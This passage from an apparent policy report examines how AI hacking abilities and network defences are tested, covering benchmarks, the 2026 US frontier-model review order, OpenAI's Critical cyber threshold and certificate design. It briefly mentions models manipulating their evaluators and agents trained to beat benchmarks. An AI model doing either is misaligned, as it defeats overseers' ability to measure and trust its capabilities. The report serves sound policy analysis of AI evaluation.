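| "We have tested our whole network." | No. The test left out 80 known devices and any that the hospital has forgotten. |
| "We fix serious weaknesses within 34 days." | No. The hospital has timed one repair. |
| "We could restore patient services within a day." | No. Nobody tested recovery. |

Practice explains little of the improvement after the repair. The staff had seen many simulated attacks by the third round, but they stopped only three attempts, and the barrier stopped the other 15 without their help.

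The hospital can support a statement about recovery without using an AI. It could wipe the staging copy early on a Saturday and time how long the weekend staff take to restore the records database and booking website from backups.

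## What testing standards have been proposed?

The invented hospital chose its own agent, budget and success check, so it can't fairly compare its results with another hospital's. A common standard would allow this comparison, but most of the standards that governments and researchers proposed in 2026 apply to AI models, and few would involve testing a hospital.

### Benchmarks as pressure on software makers

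*Tipping the Cyber Balance*, a RAND commentary from February 2026, argues that AI benchmarks could make software safer. It lists wrong settings, excessive access rights, poor monitoring and software flaws as weaknesses in the complex systems that run critical infrastructure. Attackers already exploit these weaknesses faster than defenders can deal with them, and AI speeds the attackers up.

A benchmark could help by changing what AI companies compete on. These companies already advertise how well their models write exploits. If buyers paid as much attention to scores on a test like CWE-bench, where a model has to find and repair a flaw, they would have more reason to train models to do this well. Software makers could then use the better models to check their code before selling it.

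A benchmark could also score the software. Suppose an independent laboratory gives the same AI agent the same budget to attack three suppliers' hospital booking systems, each with its default settings. The agent breaks into the first for an average of $40 and the second for $900, but fails to break into the third after the laboratory spends $5,000. A hospital could then prefer the third, and the first supplier would have a commercial reason to improve. The laboratory must be independent because a supplier that wrote its own test could leave out the parts of its software it knows are weak.

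Such a score would cover only some of the weaknesses on RAND's list. The hospital decides which staff can open which records and who watches the alerts, and no test of the supplier's product can check those decisions. Testing the product with its original settings helps a little, because a supplier that shipped a remote portal without multi-factor authentication would score badly. That would probably not have helped Change Healthcare, whose portal ran on an old server that was already in place.

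The scores would also have no effect unless buyers acted on them. Galvin quotes Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the National Academies consultation, who warns that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives favour it. Government spending could be one such incentive. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that officials work with AI companies to set a security baseline for the software the federal government buys, and raise it as attackers' abilities grow. That would give RAND's idea a customer large enough to influence suppliers.

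### The US order of June 2026

The US government has focused on testing the AI models. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, binds federal agencies but not AI companies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

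Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to help secure critical infrastructure. This release may come well before the public one. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes the access period only as up to 30 days before release.

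Officials finished the detailed voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the White House's meetings with industry. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean".

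During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, fewer employees are allowed to use them, and detailed logs record who uses them. Officials from several parts of the government take part. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role, though its deputy director didn't say which companies are participating.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the results more accurate, since a later version can do much better than an early one, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower. But it leaves less time to act on a worrying result.

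The framework leaves out open models, even though attackers can remove their safeguards. This omission matters less for now if open models do trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, because testing a new closed model then gives early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do with an open one. The warning is useful only if it reaches the people who have to prepare, and the order's provision for sharing assessments covers AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention operators.

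### What happens after a high score

Testing is voluntary on paper. The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government invites the laboratories to take part but doesn't compel them.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

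The think tank is strongly critical of the administration. Both events show that the government has other ways to delay a release, which a company would be unwise to ignore when deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" test. But they happened before officials had finished the framework, so they don't show how it works.

AI companies made further voluntary promises in an accord with Trump at the end of September. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee overseeing the teams is to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord concerns how developers monitor their own models, so it does not test operators' defences or directly test models' hacking skill.

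### Testing across borders

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share access to them. They evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results that November and December. In July 2026 they reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

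The institutes depend on companies' cooperation. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access to new models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the new agreements also cover tests after release and in classified settings, with experts from other agencies.

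Joint testing could settle some disagreements between testers. For example, AISI and Booz Allen ranked GLM-5.2 and versions of GPT-5.5 in opposite orders. If two institutes ran the same model version on each other's networks, they could find out how much of the difference came from the networks.

The order of June 2026 may make this cooperation harder. Hacking tests were originally part of CAISI's job, and deBlanc-Knowles, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, warns that a separate process for them could confuse companies about which agency to work with. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It didn't stop AISI from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off in November, which answers part of the question. Conner also wrote the Center for American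 Progress's criticism, so the two sources aren't independent.

The international network of institutes, whose non-binding advice on running tests appeared in July, has also held joint exercises. One in 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Like the British and American tests, it evaluated AI systems. The network has no power over companies or operators.

### Recommendations that reach operators

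The National Academies consultation of June 2026 gives more attention to the systems under attack. Its experts want better software, and they want organisations to adopt stronger security practices, respond faster and share more threat intelligence. They think restricting access to the strongest models can gain time, but long-term security will depend more on resilient systems. The consultation advises policymakers and does not set a test.

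CSIS supports the 30-day review of models before release and wants it to test for dangerous behaviour, such as manipulating the evaluators, as well as dangerous skills. After release, academics and independent groups would join developers and officials in a less formal review. CSIS also proposes a research centre that could study details developers normally keep secret, including model weights and training data.

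CSIS recommends that Congress require, or at least strongly encourage, a "comprehensive diagnosis" across government and civilian networks. This proposal comes closest to a national test of operators. However, "diagnosis" could mean anything from a questionnaire to a simulated attack like the hospital's.

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran RAND's trial of people with AI help, want regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models may give attackers. Developers would have to test a model together with its users, and they would need quicker methods than the RAND trial used.

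### How a score leads to a decision

A test protects nobody until someone acts on the result. The best-documented example so far is a company's own rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous abilities, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if the model can do either of two things. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes them:

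- **Zero-day exploits.** The model finds flaws and builds working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- **New attack strategies.** Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out novel strategies for a whole attack against hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the next level down, "High".

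The Critical rating led OpenAI to tighten the rules for its own staff's work with the model. It isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and protected the model's weights more strongly. It paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every agentic use of Astra for risky actions, including during training, and expanded its tests of the safeguards. OpenAI still released the model in September, as the first to reach its highest threshold for hacking.

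The definition doesn't include a benchmark score. Even Astra's 100% on ExploitBench couldn't satisfy the first condition, because ExploitBench uses known flaws in a single browser engine. The zero-days Astra found in other tests are much closer to the definition, but someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition, but AISI published that result almost three months after the release.

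Acting when a danger can't be ruled out is a much lower bar than acting when it is proved, and it is usually the better rule for precautions. Suppose extra security costs $20 million, and failing to protect a Critical model would cause an expected loss of $2 billion. If p is the chance that the model is Critical, and the precautions would prevent the whole loss, they are worth their cost when:

p × $2 billion > $20 million

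This holds for any p above 1%. A tester who waited until the model was probably Critical would accept a large expected loss to avoid a small, certain one. The calculation is different when deciding whether to withhold the model from everyone, because that causes a much larger certain loss and also takes a tool away from defenders.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the internal evaluations and made the decision, so the arrangement relies heavily on the company's judgement and honesty. An official threshold could correct for that, but the American one is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it is stricter or more lenient than OpenAI's.

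### The case for a common standard

In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues called existing evaluations of AI hacking ad hoc, and much of that criticism still applies. Developers and institutes choose their own budgets, scaffolds and success checks, so a hospital supplier, an insurer and a regulator could draw different conclusions from the same percentage. With common rules, they would at least know which scores they could compare.

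Critics have several reasons to doubt that such a standard would work.

### Models outgrow the tests

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warns that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years are "saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). ExploitBench went from publication to a perfect score in about four months. If a regulator had written the 41 flaws it tests into a standard in May, by September the standard would have been nearly useless for comparing the best models.

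A standard can set rules for replacing tasks rather than name specific ones. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) reports that Irregular ties every FrontierCyber evaluation to a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. Testers can safely compare scores only if they come from the same snapshot.

Running an old model on the new snapshot helps compare scores across the two snapshots. Suppose a model scored 60% on the spring tasks and scores 40% on the autumn ones, while its successor scores 55% on the autumn tasks. The successor is 15 points better on the same tasks, but a reader who saw only the 60% and the 55% would think progress had reversed. This answers the objection fairly well, provided the old model is still available and the new tasks are hard enough that neither model gets a perfect score.

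### Companies train to the test

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells continuous AI attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks. But if the claim is true, buyers can't tell from the scores alone whether the agents became much better hackers or just learned to do well on these tests.

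Software makers could do something similar by fixing only what the test checks. A private pool of tasks makes this much less rewarding. Suppose a testing laboratory has 500 checks and picks 50 at random each year. A supplier that fixed only the weaknesses behind last year's 50 checks would, on average, have prepared for only five of this year's, so its score would still reflect the weaknesses it had left unfixed.

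Training to the test is also less harmful in software than in AI models, because a supplier that repairs a flaw only to pass a test has still repaired it. The harm comes from neglecting other weaknesses in the meantime, so a software test needs to cover settings, logins and access rights as well as code.

### Outsiders can't check secret tests, and public tests leak

The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the US government has classified both the benchmarks and the thresholds in its framework, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Axios reports that companies at the August meeting could not photograph the final document, so they have been relying largely on memory.

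In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Critics also warn that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Keeping a benchmark secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. CVE-Bench found that two of its success checks had given agents credit for attacks that hadn't worked. A classified benchmark could have the same fault for years if its few authorised readers missed it. But publishing the tasks would let models train on them, and detailed hacking tasks could also help criminals.

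Testers can publish a benchmark's questions while withholding the answers. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, does this with its Deception Benchmark, which measures whether a model can distinguish a real vulnerability from code that only looks unsafe. According to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026), AWS publishes all 14,822 code samples without the answers, and mixes 5,127 unscored samples in with the 9,695 it scores. Users submit their models' verdicts, and AWS marks them. Outsiders can therefore read every question, but a developer who tries to optimise a model for the test doesn't know which samples count.

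Outsiders still have to trust the hidden answers. AWS had people review 100 randomly chosen scored samples, and they found no errors. At 95% confidence, that result still allows for up to about 3.6% of the answers to be wrong, or roughly 350 of the 9,695. Even with that many errors, the answers would be accurate enough for most comparisons between models, though they might not separate two with nearly equal scores. The method suits questions about code better than attacks on networks, because publishing the network would give away much of the test.

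The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes independent assessors for classified tests. It objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

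Several of these centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They could find a faulty success check but might be slower to say that the whole test measures the wrong thing.

### A certificate may reassure falsely

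In BIML (2026), the Berryville Institute advises using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks, never as security ratings. Its co-founder Gary McGraw calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer" whose best possible reading is "who knows?", because passing a test doesn't show how secure a system is. Certification has a similar limit, since Change Healthcare suffered a ransomware attack in 2024 even though some of its systems were certified.

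A standard can limit the damage by restricting the wording of certificates. Instead of the indefensible "Secure against AI attack," an issuer could accurately write "This version of the software withstood this agent, with this starting access and budget, in 20 attempts in July 2026," and a buyer could see what the statement leaves out.

A certificate also needs an early expiry date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded when it arrived about two months after Sol's broad release. A network owner who relied on Sol's failures would have had out-of-date evidence from then on. The EU's rules for banks allow up to three years between tests, and a certificate valid for that long would have been out of date for nearly all of that time.

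Careful wording only partly answers the objection, because people under pressure will still read a certificate as a pass. A hospital board that sees a certificate on a supplier's website is unlikely to look up the token budget. Regulators could require suppliers to publish both failed and successful tests, which would make the certificate look less like a guarantee.

### Small operators can't pay

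The organisations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls "trailing-edge" already struggle with basic security. A compulsory test could use up money they need for repairs. A small water utility that hired a specialist for ten days at $2,000 a day would spend $20,000 on the test, and might then be unable to afford to fix the weaknesses it found.

Testing shared products instead would spread the cost. Suppose 2,000 utilities use the same control software and a thorough test of it costs $200,000. That comes to $100 per utility, compared with $20,000 each, or $40 million in total, if every utility hired its own specialist. The supplier would also fix each flaw once for all of them. This is probably the strongest argument for the kind of software benchmark that RAND's commentary suggests.

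It would leave each utility's own passwords, network layout and staff untested. Sperisen and colleagues think that tests now need active defenders, which makes them much more complex and expensive to build. A utility with one technician can't supply a defending team, and it would learn little about that technician from a test that used someone else's defenders.

Public money could cover some of the gap. The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models. It also sets up a voluntary clearing house to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm findings and prioritise repairs. CSIS wants Congress to fund work by vulnerable groups, including small businesses, local utilities and the people who maintain open-source software. Paying for repairs may matter more than supplying tools, because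 many small operators already know about weaknesses they haven't been able to fix.

### Three designs

The objections apply more to some kinds of standard than to others. Governments could adopt a fixed benchmark, set common rules for running and reporting tests, or create a permanent body that keeps writing new private tests.

| | Fixed benchmark | Rules for running and reporting | Permanent testing body |
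|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The tasks and scoring | The method and what testers disclose | The duty to replace old tasks |
| Main advantage | Cheap, and anyone can repeat it | Readers can see why two scores differ | Models can't train on the tasks in advance |
| Main weakness | Models learn it or reach 100% | The tasks may still be easy or irrelevant | Costly, and outsiders must trust the body |
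| Closest example | ExploitBench | The international network's advice | AISI's work on cyber ranges |

A fixed benchmark is most useful when what it tests changes slowly. For example, it could check year after year whether every new remote access product requires a second factor, with the aim that all of them eventually score 100%. But if every frontier AI model scores 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer show which model is better.

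Rules for running and reporting tests would be the easiest to introduce. They require no new laboratory, and they would have prevented some of the confusion in 2026, such as comparisons between scores with a two-hour limit and scores with no time limit. The rules would make a weak test easier to recognise but would not make it stronger, since a developer could follow all of them and still test its model on puzzles from five years ago.

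A permanent body would keep the tests difficult, but it would have to work quickly. If each new network took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and stayed useful for two months, the body would need at least three teams building in parallel to have one useful network at all times. It would also need tests covering the flaws, industrial systems and defenders that company networks leave out.

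The permanent body and the reporting rules work best together. The body could keep its current tasks private, publish its methods and retired tasks, and let outside assessors inspect the rest. Its results would then be useful for decisions about what a model can do, like OpenAI's or the NSA's. A benchmark of the products would be more useful to a hospital choosing booking software, and it could start with a simple test of whether a stolen password is enough to get in.
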